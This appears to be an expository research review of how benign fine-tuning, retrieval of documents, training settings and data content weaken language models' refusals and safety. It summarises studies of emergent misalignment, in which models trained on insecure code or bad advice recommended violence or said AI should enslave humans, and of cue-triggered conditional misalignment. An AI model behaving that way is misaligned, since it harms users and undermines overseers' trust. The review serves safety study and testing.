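Hawkins, Rawal and colleagues (2026), in *The Heterogeneous Safety Impacts of Benign Multilingual Fine-Tuning*, tested whether the language of harmless data matters. They had a language model write 1,000 examples in the style of Dolly, checked that none touched on safety, and translated them into eight other languages. They then fine-tuned two small models from each of three families, Gemma 3, Llama 3.2 and Qwen3, on each language separately, with three random seeds. Including variations in the settings, the study covered 357 models. They tested each model on SORRY-Bench in English and in the language of its training data, using translated prompts that native speakers had corrected.

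After training on the Portuguese examples, the 4-billion-parameter Gemma model complied with four times as many harmful requests in Portuguese as before. Its compliance with harmful requests in English hardly changed after training on the English examples, and generally fell after training in other languages. A Brazilian company that tested only in English could therefore wrongly conclude that its model had become safer.

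The fourfold figure is measured from a low starting point, because before training most of these models complied less often in other languages than in English. Translation errors are unlikely to explain the figure. Reviewers found that 1% of the sampled Portuguese training examples were inaccurate and that 94% of the Portuguese replies kept their meaning when translated back into English for the judge. The Irish results are much less reliable, because 17% of training examples were inaccurate and only 74% of replies were translated back correctly.

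Measures of general ability did not consistently predict harmful compliance. Hawkins, Rawal and colleagues ran a short version of MMLU, a widely used test of knowledge, on every model. Higher scores went with more harmful compliance in the 1-billion-parameter Gemma model, but with less in the Llama model of the same size. The Gemma model's compliance with harmless instructions hardly changed, even though its compliance with harmful ones often doubled.

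Qwen models mostly became less compliant. The smallest also followed fewer harmless instructions, which suggests that it was degrading overall. In a smaller check on larger models, an 8-billion-parameter Llama became more compliant with English requests, while Qwen models with 8 and 14 billion parameters became less compliant. The difference between families therefore also appears in larger models.

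### Adding documents without changing the weights

Companies can customise a model without changing its weights by supplying documents for it to draw on, which is called *retrieval-augmented generation*, or RAG. To test whether this affects safety, An, Zhang and Dredze (2025), in the Bloomberg study *RAG LLMs are Not Safer*, put 5,592 harmful questions to eleven models with and without documents. In the runs with documents, a search system picked five paragraphs from English Wikipedia for each question, and the model was instructed to answer only from those. Llama Guard 2 judged the replies.

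Eight of the eleven models gave markedly more unsafe answers when given documents. Llama 3 8B's share of unsafe answers rose from 0.3% to 9.2%. An and colleagues then used two models to check whether the paragraphs themselves contained harmful answers, and counted a set of five paragraphs as unsafe if at least one contained a harmful answer.

| Model | Unsafe replies, no documents | With safe documents | With unsafe documents |
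|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 0.3% | 7.9% | 31.5% |
| Llama 3 70B | 1.8% | 6.9% | 34.6% |
| GPT-4o | 3.6% | 11.4% | 38.3% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.3% | 0.7% | 6.8% |
| Mistral 7B v0.3 | 20.5% | 35.0% | 73.9% |
| Gemma 7B | 3.4% | 2.2% | 15.9% |

Unsafe documents had the larger effect, but only 5.3% of the sets were unsafe. For Llama 3 8B, safe sets therefore contributed 0.947 × 7.9 = 7.5 percentage points of the 9.2% total, or about four-fifths of the unsafe replies. Some of these replies put harmless facts to harmful use. In one, the model turned a passage about police tracking vehicles by GPS into advice on evading pursuit. In others, the model did not follow its instruction and added harmful details from its training.

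Gemma 7B's low figures probably reflect a failure at the task rather than an ability to detect danger, because the model also declined 22.2% of harmless questions that the documents could answer.

Even one document changed the models' behaviour. *Safety Degradation in AI Agents* (2025) reports the same for models that can search for information themselves. Tuning the system to search better raised the share of relevant documents among the top five results from 16.8% to 49.7%, but safety still declined.

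A later experiment separates the possible causes more cleanly. Indira Saravanan and Fraser (2026), in *RAG-Safety-Bench*, chose the Wikipedia articles themselves instead of using a search system. They gave five open-weight models 346 harmful questions under four conditions: no documents, documents that contained the answer, documents on the same topic without the answer, and random harmless documents. They counted a reply as unsafe if at least two of three judges flagged it.

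All five models gave unsafe replies most often when a document contained the answer. When the documents were on topic but lacked the answer, Gemma, Llama and Ministral returned to roughly their original rates or below, Phi-4's rate rose slightly, and only Qwen 2.5's rose clearly. Qwen refused a question about dispersing a chemical agent when it had no documents. With on-topic documents, it noted that they lacked the answer and then supplied its own steps. Random documents produced the fewest unsafe replies, partly because the models said that the information was missing. That protection would disappear if someone later added a file with the answer.

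The two studies agree about documents that contain harmful answers and differ about harmless ones. They used different models and questions, and An and colleagues also changed the instruction when they added documents, so their comparison does not fully isolate the effect of the documents. Indira Saravanan and Fraser ran their test only once. Under either result, a company cannot use a refusal score for the bare model to predict how the model will behave with the company's files and instructions in the prompt.

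### Learning rate, epochs and prompt template

Developers who fine-tune a model control several settings that affect refusals. The *learning rate* determines how far each training step moves the weights, and the *batch size* is the number of examples used in each step. When Qi and colleagues raised Llama 2's learning rate from 0.00002 to 0.00005 and used smaller batches, harmfulness generally increased.

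A low learning rate does not fully protect a model's safety behaviour. *DataRx* (2026) reports that a Mistral model lost much of its safety even at a learning rate of 0.00002. Higher rates usually improved task accuracy, so a developer who tunes only for accuracy will tend to choose a rate that puts refusals at greater risk. The paper suggests that earlier work may have underestimated the danger because it used cautious settings on models that started out safer.

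LoRA's scaling factor has a similar effect. It equals $\alpha/r$, where $r$ is the rank and $\alpha$ is a number the developer chooses. Hawkins, Rawal and colleagues used a factor of 8 in their main experiments and repeated some with a factor of 2. Gemma 3 1B complied with 30.2% of the English requests before training on the English examples, 44.1% after training with a factor of 2, and 65.5% after training with a factor of 8.

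The number of training epochs has no consistent effect. In Fraser and colleagues' experiments, compliance with harmful requests stayed high or kept rising over five epochs. Vishnubhotla and colleagues found that harmfulness generally rose in the first two epochs and then declined, while task accuracy kept improving. In the multilingual study, five epochs often reduced harmful compliance to zero, apparently because the models had stopped working. Developers therefore have to test the specific version they plan to release.

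The text around a user's question also matters. A *prompt template* is the fixed wording and markers that a developer puts around each question, and it may include a safety prompt that tells the model to avoid harmful answers. In *Keeping LLMs Aligned After Fine-tuning*, Lyu, Zhao and colleagues (2024) trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on school mathematics with and without a safety prompt, then tested each version with and without one. The test used 400 harmful requests from categories in which fine-tuned models often fail.

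| Safety prompt in training | Safety prompt in use | Attack success rate | Mathematics score |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | No | 2.8% | 20.3% |
| No fine-tuning | Yes | 0.0% | 6.5% |
| No | No | 11.0% | 33.4% |
| Yes | Yes | 18.1% | 33.5% |
| Yes | No | 6.8% | 31.6% |
| No | Yes | 1.1% | 30.0% |

Developers normally keep the template the same in training and in use, since a mismatch can hurt accuracy, but including the safety prompt both times gave the worst safety result here. Adding it only after training kept the attack success rate near 1%, though it lowered the mathematics score by about three points. Lyu and colleagues call this method "Pure Tuning, Safe Testing", and it also reduced the damage to safety in Mistral 7B and GPT-3.5 Turbo.

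For their 2023 figures, Qi and colleagues used the same template for training and testing. When Lyu and colleagues used that template for both, the attack success rate rose from 4.8% to 46.4%. When they trained with it but tested with the safety prompt, the rate was 1.0%. Part of the harm that Qi and colleagues measured may therefore have depended on the template. All three models in the template experiments are now old, so a developer should check that the method works on a current one.

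### From general to specialist data

Alpaca and Dolly cover subjects that the models already know well. Medical notes or telecom standards may contain more that is new to them, and the experiment with self-written answers suggests that unfamiliar content does more damage to safety behaviour. Specialist data can also resemble harmful requests, as when a pharmacist's training examples discuss lethal doses or a bank's describe how fraud works. A model might learn from these examples to answer such questions more freely or to handle them with more care, and experiments on general data cannot show which.

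These tests also do not measure domain-specific harm, and RAG-Safety-Bench leaves out specialised advice. To isolate the effect of a specialist subject, researchers would need to train one copy of a model on specialist examples and another on general examples of the same number, length and format, then test both on general requests and on requests from the profession.

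## Experiments with medical, legal, financial and telecom data

Seth, Sadhu and colleagues (2026) made part of that comparison in *A Unified Faithful Library for Auditing and Repairing Safety Drift*. They developed SafeTune, a software library for measuring and repairing the safety of fine-tuned models, and trained four aligned models on up to five kinds of harmless data: school mathematics, computer code, Dolly's general instructions, medical data and legal data. They do not name the medical and legal data sets or report matching any of the sets for length or format, so the study compares typical data of each kind and does not isolate the effect of subject matter.

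### One recipe, five kinds of data

Seth and colleagues trained every model for one epoch using LoRA at rank 16 and a learning rate of 0.00002. They then took the unweighted average of each model's refusal rates on seven benchmarks. The benchmarks include HarmBench, SORRY-Bench and AdvBench, which is a list of 520 bluntly worded harmful requests. Another contains only prompts written to get round refusals, which may partly explain why even the original models' average refusal rates were only 66% to 80%.

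| Model | Average refusal rate before | Mathematics | Code | Dolly | Medical | Legal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 80.3% | −2.8 | −29.2 | −39.9 | −23.8 | −28.4 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 78.1% | −5.6 | −64.5 | −44.2 | −15.7 | −35.9 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 70.1% | 0.0 | −22.9 | −26.4 | not tested | not tested |
| Qwen3 4B | 65.5% | −4.6 | −0.3 | −31.1 | not tested | not tested |

The last five columns give the change in percentage points. Refusal rates fell in 15 of the 16 combinations of model and training data, by 0.3 to 64.5 points. Training on mathematics did little to reduce refusals in any model. Training on code left the 3-billion-parameter Llama refusing only 13.6% of harmful requests but hardly affected Qwen.

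The two Llama models lost between 15.7 and 35.9 points after training on medical and legal data. These losses are serious, but both models lost more after training on Dolly, a general dataset, which suggests that unfamiliar subject matter is not the main danger.

Each figure comes from a single run with one random seed. Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, trained eight chat models on five data sets with three seeds each. Compliance with harmful requests typically differed by 5 points between seeds, and in the worst case by 26. The 8-point gap between the two Llamas on medical data is therefore weak evidence of a real difference, but chance is unlikely to explain a fall of 64.5 points.

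The average also hides a conflict between two benchmarks. After medical training, Llama 3.1 8B refused 79.5% of HarmBench's requests but only 22.1% of AdvBench's, although AdvBench is normally the easier test. In a separate SafeTune case, an original Llama refused 96% of AdvBench's requests and 87% of HarmBench's. The scoring methods may explain this. SafeTune scores HarmBench with a trained classifier but AdvBench by matching keywords at the start of each reply, which may have missed reworded refusals. If the true AdvBench figure were also 79.5%, the seven-benchmark average would be 8 points higher and the loss from medical data would be about 16 points instead of 24.

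### Telecom questions and telecom text

Djuhera and colleagues fine-tuned three models on three telecom question-and-answer datasets drawn from technical standards and engineering practice. To test the fine-tuned models, they had telecom experts write TeleHarm, a set of 125 harmful requests that range from attacks on radio hardware to invasions of customers' privacy. The table gives the share of replies that Llama Guard 3 labelled harmful.

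| Model | Before | TSpecLLM (80 questions) | TeleQnA (8,000) | TeleData (600,000) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 2.3% | 14.0% | 10.5% | 28.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5.5% | 16.0% | 16.0% | 22.0% |
| Qwen2 7B | 7.0% | 18.0% | 14.5% | 26.0% |

All nine fine-tuned models became more harmful but also better at telecom questions, so the harmfulness scores do not come from broken models. Several of the percentages do not match a whole number of replies out of 125, and Djuhera and colleagues do not say whether they averaged several runs, so small differences in the table are best ignored.

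Training on TSpecLLM, the smallest data set, did surprisingly large damage to safety. Djuhera and colleagues kept a fifth of each set for testing, which left 64 TSpecLLM questions for training. With 32 examples per step and five epochs, the weights changed only ten times. By the same calculation, training on TeleQnA took about 1,000 steps and did no more damage on average, while training on TeleData took about 30,000 and did clearly more.

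Llama 2 also gave harmful replies to more of the general harmful requests after training on TeleData. The rate reached 36.7% on DirectHarm, the collection Lyu and colleagues used in their template experiments, and 20.1% on HexPhi, from Qi and colleagues. One table in the telecom paper gives the original rates as 5% and 2% respectively, and another reverses them. Either way, both rates rose by at least 15 percentage points.

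Models that had gone through continued pre-training did far worse. Djuhera and colleagues compared two such models, published by other researchers, with the original makers' aligned versions.

| Model | Telecom prompts | DirectHarm | HexPhi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, maker's version | 6.5% | 12.2% | 6.9% |
| Llama 3 8B, telecom version | 43.8% | 78.2% | 73.0% |
| Gemma 2B, maker's version | 5.5% | 6.8% | 3.0% |
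| Gemma 2B, telecom version | 50.0% | 77.7% | 88.5% |

The telecom versions gave harmful replies to most of the general requests and to about half of the telecom ones. Their developers started from base models and included no explicit safety examples in the later instruction training, so these results don't show that telecom text destroyed the models' refusals. Isolating the effect of the telecom text would require giving the same base models the same instruction training without it. Whether the refusals were lost or never trained makes no practical difference to a company that buys such a model, but it does change the remedy, because there may be little earlier safety training to restore.

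### What general refusal tests miss in lending and medicine

Results on TeleHarm moved in the same direction as those on the general benchmarks. In lending, however, a general test detected almost none of the loss of safety behaviour. Seth and colleagues trained an assistant on 1,035 loan decisions and tested it on ordinary harmful requests and on prompts that pressed it to break fair-lending rules.

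| Measure | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests refused | 91.5% | 87.5% |
| Fair-lending prompts refused | 8.3% | 0.0% |
| Fair-lending replies that gave a protected trait, such as sex or religion, as a reason | 66.7% | 95.8% |
| Quality of loan decisions (score) | 0.341 | 0.524 |

A lender that looked only at the first and last rows would have seen a much better assistant that refused slightly less often. Seth and colleagues describe the fair-lending result as a collapse, but much of the failure was already present in the original model, which refused only 8.3% of these prompts and gave discriminatory reasons in two-thirds of its replies.

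The fair-lending test also seems to have used only 24 prompts, since every percentage is a multiple of 1/24. If so, the collapse in refusals was a drop from two to none, which could easily be chance. The number of replies with discriminatory reasons would have risen from 16 to 23, which is harder to attribute to chance.

Seth and colleagues also built a clinical assistant by training Llama 3.2 3B on 8,000 conversations between patients and doctors. Its refusal rate fell from 87.0% to 57.5% on HarmBench and from 96.0% to 81.5% on AdvBench, while its accuracy on medical exam questions barely changed (52.5% to 50.6%). The assistant began to answer questions about making illegal drugs. When asked how a nurse could take controlled drugs from a dispensing cabinet without leaving a record, it repeated a stock sentence about regulatory requirements, without helping or declining. SORRY-Bench's rules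 would count that malfunction as a refusal.

*Stress-testing medical large language models reveals latent safety pathology beyond benchmark accuracy* (Shen, Wu and Yu, 2026) tested clinical judgment rather than refusals. It compared Qwen3-8B with a version fine-tuned on medical dialogues and exam questions. Clinicians wrote each case in two versions, one clean and one altered to resemble a real consultation, with changes such as irrelevant detail, everyday language, emotional outbursts and events told out of order. There were six kinds of alteration, with 40 pairs of cases for each. Another language model scored the answers, and clinicians checked a sample.

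In one set, the patient's account contradicts the clinical findings, such as when a patient denies drinking but blood tests point to alcohol damage. Qwen3-8B judged 33 of the 40 cases correctly without the contradiction and reversed 9 of those judgments when it was present. The medical version judged 28 correctly and reversed 14 of those. In another set, the two cases in each pair differed only in details such as the patient's sex, age or place of residence. Qwen3-8B extracted noticeably different clinical facts in 6 of 40 pairs, and the medical version in 13.

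Shen and colleagues conclude that medical training made the model worse on every safety measure, but their own figures are mixed. The medical version was slightly better at extracting facts from emotional accounts, although both versions were very poor at it. It also corrected six wrong judgments after the contradiction appeared, compared with two for the original. With these corrections, the medical version scored 20 of 40 on contradictory cases, and the original scored 26.

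The significance tests compare the medical model with itself on clean cases or with other models, but never with Qwen3-8B, the model it was fine-tuned from. If the two models' cases are treated as independent samples, gaps at least as large as those between 9 of 33 and 14 of 28, or between 6 of 40 and 13 of 40, would each arise by chance about 11% of the time. Differences of this size in one pair of models are a good reason to run such tests on other medical models, but they do not establish that medical fine-tuning generally makes clinical judgment less stable.

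### Much smaller changes in models of 1 to 2.6 billion parameters

Paramkusham trained three small models on healthcare, legal and financial data and found that they refused almost as often afterwards. The healthcare data combined medical exam questions with questions about research to be answered yes, no or maybe. In the legal data, the model had to choose the correct holding of a court case or find clauses in contracts. The financial data combined general financial instructions with sentences to label as positive or negative.

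Of the study's 216 runs, 162 also tested remedies and 54 used only ordinary domain training. Eighteen of those 54 used TinyLlama, which refused none of HarmBench's 200 plain requests even before training, so the evidence on whether refusals survive comes from the other 36 runs, on Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B. Half of these 36 used training data with added misleading statements and other distortions, which made no consistent difference. The table gives averages over three seeds for the undistorted data.

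| Model and measure | Before | Healthcare | Legal | Finance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, attack success rate | 1.5% | 11.8% | 2.2% | 4.3% |
| Llama 3.2 1B, attack success rate | 8.5% | 13.3% | 10.2% | 11.2% |
| Gemma 2 2B, truthfulness score | 0.531 | 0.462 | 0.523 | 0.475 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, truthfulness score | 0.434 | 0.408 | 0.456 | 0.456 |

In the figures Paramkusham corrected for the apostrophe error, the attack success rate rose by an average of 3.3 percentage points across the 36 runs. It rose in 11 of the 12 combinations of model, subject and data condition. The other studies also found a rise, though of a different size. The largest rise was for Gemma on healthcare, where the number of harmful requests that succeeded went from 3 out of 200 to about 24, which is still a low rate but an eightfold increase that a hospital would want to know about.

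Truthfulness declined more in some cases, as measured by TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that models often answer fluently but falsely. Gemma's score fell 13% after healthcare training and 11% after financial training, while Llama's rose slightly after legal and financial training.

The legal result may understate the risk. Training truncated every example at 512 tokens, and the legal inputs were much longer than the medical ones, so the models may have learned less from the 15,000 legal examples than they would have from the full text.

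### Testing the explanations

Model size does not explain why Paramkusham's models stayed safe. Fraser and colleagues found that the same model, Llama 3.2 1B, could comply with most of SORRY-Bench's requests after general training. Their benchmark is broader, but that alone cannot explain so wide a gap. In SafeTune's experiments, the 3-billion-parameter Llama lost more safety than the 8-billion one on every kind of data except medical. Cao and colleagues found that training on general instructions or code raised harmful compliance to between 23% and 34% in the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3, and to between 13% and 22% in the 32-billion version. If size matters, larger models seem to stay safer after training.

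**Starting safety** limits how much safety a model can lose, as TinyLlama's results illustrate. This may partly explain SafeTune's results, in which the two Llama models had the highest refusal rates at the start and the largest drops after training on Dolly. All four models' refusal rates ended between 34% and 44%, much as different models' toxicity rates had converged after the same training. A model that starts out less safe can still get much worse. In tests by Cao and colleagues, Ministral 8B complied with 24.3% of harmful requests at the start and 91.7% after one training run on code. In Paramkusham's tests, Gemma 2 2B started out almost fully safe and kept most of that safety.

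**The amount of training** does not explain why refusals fell less in Paramkusham's study than in that of Seth and colleagues. Paramkusham trained for three epochs instead of one, at ten times the learning rate. Both studies, like Cao's, used LoRA at rank 16, with the same scaling factor and on the same kinds of weight matrices.

Even light training can weaken refusals. In the runs by Cao and colleagues that ended with clearly weaker refusals, compliance with harmful requests had typically risen by 9 points after 200 training examples and by 22 points at the end. The result after ten training steps on telecom questions fits this pattern. The choice between LoRA and full fine-tuning also matters. On the same three data sets, two models complied with 23% to 59% of harmful requests after LoRA and 41% to 84% after full fine-tuning, although the learning rates differed.

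The choice of judge is a weaker explanation for Paramkusham's small changes than it first appears. Paramkusham used keyword matching and did not check the replies with a trained judge. Keyword matching exaggerates the damage when replies are meaningless, and it would have to have missed a great deal of compliance to explain the gap with SafeTune's results. The use of plain requests does not explain the small changes either, because Cao and colleagues also used undisguised requests, from HarmBench and AdvBench, and found large losses after general training.

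Whether a published medical model appears safer than its original can depend on the test. *When Medical Safety Alignment Fails* (2026) reports an unsafe-response score of 61.2 for UltraMedical, a medical version of Llama 3.1 8B, compared with 1.6 for the original. However, *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) reports a consistent safety improvement for UltraMedical.

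**Data format** has the best support. Cao and colleagues compared three data sets of open-ended instructions (Alpaca, Dolly and Code-Alpaca) with two that pose a defined task, GSM8K (school mathematics problems) and MedQA (medical exam questions). Every LoRA run used 1,600 examples and the same settings. Two judge models from different families labelled the replies to 288 harmful requests and agreed on 98.7% of the replies from the seven main models. The table gives the range of harmful compliance over three seeds for five of the eight models.

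| Model | Before | Alpaca | Dolly | Code-Alpaca | GSM8K | MedQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.7% | 34–59% | 34–58% | 36–43% | 0.3% | 1.0–1.4% |
| Ministral 8B | 24.3% | 64–68% | 46–52% | 77–92% | 22–25% | 23–28% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 7.3% | 18–24% | 10–18% | 14–15% | 4.5–5.9% | 1.7–4.2% |
| OLMo 2 13B | 1.0% | 19–29% | 29–48% | 7–12% | 24–36% | 0.3% |
| Qwen3 32B | 2.1% | 13–22% | 16–22% | 14–17% | 0.3–1.0% | 0.3–0.7% |

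None of the 24 runs on MedQA, three for each of the eight models, raised compliance by more than 4 points, and many lowered it. Medical subject matter alone is therefore not enough to weaken refusals. Paramkusham's healthcare data also includes MedQA, while the SafeTune assistant that lost 29.5 points on HarmBench was trained on free-flowing conversations with patients. For a hospital, training a model to pick diagnostic codes may be less risky than training it to chat, even with the same patients' records.

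The explanation has exceptions. GSM8K consists of defined tasks, and training on it left seven models almost unchanged but raised OLMo's compliance by 23 to 35 points with every seed. Paramkusham's financial data included open-ended, Alpaca-style instructions, yet the attack success rate rose by less than 3 points in both aligned models. Something other than format must have kept the measured increase small, perhaps the financial subject matter, the labelling examples mixed in with the instructions, or compliance that the keyword judge missed.

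## Experiments on what the training data contain

If training on exam questions leaves refusals intact but training on chats with patients does not, a company might try to protect its model by choosing or cleaning its training data. Software can find abusive language and customers' names fairly cheaply, and experts can find wrong advice at greater expense. But the samples that weaken refusals most may contain none of these, so this kind of cleaning may miss them.

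### Toxic text

The earliest studies of toxic training text were done before most models were trained to refuse requests. Samuel Gehman and colleagues reported in RealToxicityPrompts (2020) that further training on non-toxic text reduced toxic output more than banning bad words did, although no method they tried was fully reliable. In 2021, Johannes Welbl and colleagues found that measures such as filtering improved automatic toxicity scores but made models worse at handling text about marginalised groups and text in their dialects. Albert Xu and colleagues found similar damage that year for African American English and for text that mentions minority identities. They traced it to toxicity datasets in which harmless features of such language are correlated with the label "toxic". A company that filters its support logs by toxicity score could therefore lose more messages from some groups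 of customers than from others.

More recently, researchers have studied whether toxic text also weakens refusals. In *Accidental Vulnerability*, Pandey, Simko and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on six datasets: Alpaca, three small professional sets, and two sets whose answers comply with harmful requests. They then tested each model with harmful requests reworked by three automatic attack methods. The average attack success rate rose from 18.8% before fine-tuning to 20.4% after Alpaca and 21.7% after legal or cybersecurity data, but to 42.5% and 61.7% after the two harmful sets. Attacks tended to succeed more often on models trained on datasets with more toxic wording (rank correlation of about 0.7).

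That correlation is weak evidence that toxic wording causes the damage. The published p-values match a sample of 18 data points, so the analysis apparently counted each of the six datasets three times. With only six points, a correlation of 0.7 would arise by chance more than a tenth of the time. The two harmful sets also taught the model to comply, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of rude words from the effect of harmful answers. Alpaca's small effect is surprising, since it did far more damage to the same model in the runs by Cao and colleagues. Pandey and colleagues stopped each run once the training error reached a set level, which may have limited the damage.

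### Personal information

Support logs contain names, addresses and booking numbers, which companies often have legal reasons to remove. Choudhari and Singh, in *The Hidden Costs of Domain Fine-Tuning*, tested whether removing them also helps models keep refusing harmful requests. They fine-tuned open chat models of up to 8 billion parameters on three versions of a dataset of 5,000 real pairs of booking-support messages. One version left out personal information, another kept it, and the third kept it but swapped the speakers' roles.

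Before training, the models strongly refused 42.6% of SORRY-Bench's requests on average. Afterwards, they strongly refused less than 10%. Safety declined most in models whose training data still contained personal information, and at least a tenth of those models' replies were harmful and also leaked personal details. Some models leaked identifiers when asked philosophical questions unrelated to bookings. Swapping the roles reduced the leaks somewhat but did not reliably restore refusals.

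Choudhari and Singh conclude that removing personal information is a "first-order safety intervention". Their results support removing it, but refusals also weakened in the models trained without it. Booking support consists of open-ended conversation, so this weakening fits the pattern Cao and colleagues found for data format.

Fine-tuning can increase or reduce how much sensitive information a model leaks. *Unintended Memorization of Sensitive Information in Fine-Tuned Language Models* (2026) reports that training on synthetic documents increased leaks of every kind. On a small pathology dataset, total leaks fell but leaks of names rose, so a hospital that looked only at the total would miss the rise.

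A model can also misuse information that it never memorised. In *Privacy Collapse*, Goel, Emde and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini on 3,000 real customer-support conversations. They tested the models on 493 scenarios in which an assistant with access to someone's information has to judge what it may share. Accuracy fell by 17.1% and 18.9% respectively, relative to the original models. Training on conversations about emotional experiences reduced it by 24.3% and 20.4%, while training on school mathematics had no measurable effect. Scores on a test of harmful tasks changed by at most 2% after training on the customer-support or emotional conversations, so a refusal test would not have detected the drop in accuracy.

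To find the cause, Goel and colleagues wrote two equally useful answers to each of 3,000 office tasks. In one, the assistant asks permission before it looks through emails or files, and in the other it uses whatever it can access. Training on the permission-seeking answers reduced accuracy by less than 1.5%. Training on the other answers reduced it by 70.2% on average across the models, although using the information was appropriate in every training example. A filter that searches for names would not flag such answers.

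Adding irrelevant personal details to the emotional conversations reduced accuracy further, but not in proportion to the amount of detail. GPT-4o-mini's accuracy fell by 24.3% without these details, 33.3% with demographic details, and 28.5% with both demographic and financial details.

### Wrong advice

Training a model on wrong answers about one subject teaches it to give wrong answers on that subject. It can also make the model misbehave on unrelated subjects, an effect known as *emergent misalignment*.

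In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests paired with insecure code, with no mention of the security flaws in the answers. The fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers to 20% of a set of innocent questions, such as what it would do as ruler of the world, while the original model gave none. The fine-tuned model sometimes recommended violence or said that AI should enslave humans. With GPT-4.1, the rate of misaligned answers was about 50%.

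Secure code did not have this effect, and neither did the same insecure code when the user had asked for it, for instance to teach a class. Betley and colleagues therefore suspect that the apparent intent behind an answer matters as well as its content. Their models typically still refused openly harmful requests, so a company that ran only a refusal benchmark could release such a model without noticing the problem.

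Training on bad professional advice can cause the same problem. Betley and colleagues cite experiments in which Turner and colleagues (2025) trained models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or reckless sports recommendations, and found misalignment rates of up to 40%. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) found misalignment after training on wrong advice in eight fields, including health, law and personal finance. Subtly wrong answers, which reviewers are more likely to miss, caused slightly more misalignment than absurd ones.

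Real datasets are rarely wrong throughout, so the OpenAI team also mixed correct and incorrect answers, keeping the total at 6,000. Mild misalignment appeared when 25% of the health advice was subtly wrong, but in the coding data it appeared only when 75% of the code was insecure. Adding ordinary chat also weakened the effect. *Activation Oracles* (2025) mixed each of Turner's three datasets with an equal amount of chat and trained two models on each mixture. Only one of the six models was clearly misaligned, with a misalignment rate of 18%.

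A low score after mixing does not prove that the model is safe. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) describes models trained on 6,000 recipes, of which 10% to 30% were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. The models gave no misaligned answers to general questions, but they did when the questions contained cues related to the harmful recipes, and more often as the share of those recipes rose. The OpenAI team found a similar warning sign inside GPT-4o, where an internal feature associated with toxic characters became more active when only 5% of the data was bad, while the misalignment score was still zero.

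Further training on correct answers quickly reduces misalignment. About 120 examples of secure code reduced the misalignment score of OpenAI's insecure-code model to 0.1%, and a similar amount of correct health advice reduced it to 0.5%. On a wider set of tests, some bad behaviours had not fully returned to their original level even after more training. The model corrected with health advice still wrote more insecure code than the model corrected with secure code, so corrective examples should come from the same field as the errors.

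*An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that misalignment dropped sharply after training on only 40 examples of good financial advice, but also that the good answers were much longer than the bad ones. When the lengths were matched, the model still recovered quickly, and training it on bad advice again could make it misaligned again.

Researchers had language models write most of the bad answers in these experiments. When OpenAI trained models on wrong answers written by people, broad misalignment appeared only in models that had also become slightly incoherent or had been slightly misaligned to begin with. The ordinary mistakes in a company's records may therefore be less dangerous than these rates suggest. Checking answers for accuracy is still worthwhile, because correct versions of the same datasets did not cause comparable misalignment. Reviewers with little time would benefit from knowing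 which errors matter most, and *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026) argues that sorting data simply into good and bad overlooks such differences.

### Scoring samples that look harmless

Fine-tuning on either Alpaca or Dolly weakens a model's refusals, yet removing abuse, names and errors would leave most of both datasets in place. Researchers have therefore tried to score each sample by its likely effect on the model instead of by its wording.

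Many of these scores use the *gradient*, which gives the direction in which training on a sample would move the weights. *Follow the Gradient* (Reddy, Abbas and colleagues, 2026) summarises an influential 2024 experiment by He and colleagues that compared 100 harmless samples whose gradients resembled those of harmful ones with 100 random samples. Training on the first group raised the attack success rate to over 70%, compared with 13% for the random group. If the risk is this concentrated, removing a small part of a dataset could prevent much of the damage.

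Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring*, developed a score called SQSD, which works as follows:

1. Two reference copies of the model, one trained towards safe answers and one towards unsafe answers, provide a "safety direction" and a "danger direction". Each is the difference between the copy's weights and the original's.
2. For every sample, the method calculates how a single training step would change the weights.
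3. The score is the extent to which this change points in the danger direction, minus the extent to which it points in the safety direction.

In symbols, the score of sample $z$ is

$$\mathrm{SQSD}(z)=\sum_m \left\langle \frac{\Delta W_m(z)}{\lVert \Delta W_m(z)\rVert},\ \hat V_{\mathrm{danger},m}-\hat V_{\mathrm{safety},m}\right\rangle$$

Here $\Delta W_m(z)$ is the change to weight matrix $m$, and $\hat V$ is a reference direction scaled to length one. The angle brackets denote an inner product, which is large when two changes point the same way. The formula divides by the size of the change because samples with short answers otherwise tended to score too high.

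To test the score, the researchers ranked the samples in each dataset, formed five groups of 1,000 from riskiest to safest, and trained a separate model on each group. The table gives attack success rates on a set of harmful questions, as judged by Llama Guard 3.

| Model and data | Riskiest group | Second | Third | Fourth | Safest group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B, Dolly | 71.3% | 29.5% | 10.2% | 7.3% | 2.6% |
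| Qwen3 8B, Alpaca | 50.9% | 19.1% | 18.7% | 7.3% | 3.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, Dolly | 79.8% | 57.3% | 37.5% | 5.3% | 4.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, Alpaca | 65.8% | 27.3% | 25.5% | 9.6% | 0.4% |
| Llama 2 7B, Dolly | 45.3% | 14.7% | 5.5% | 2.6% | 0.4% |
| Llama 2 7B, Alpaca | 30.0% | 1.5% | 2.0% | 0.0% | 0.2% |

The gap between the ends is large in every row. The experiment does not directly test how much better this method is than dropping samples at random, which a company would also want to know. The five groups for Qwen3 and Dolly average 24%, a rough guide to what 1,000 random samples might do, compared with 2.6% for the safest group. But the company would have to discard most of its data to get that result.

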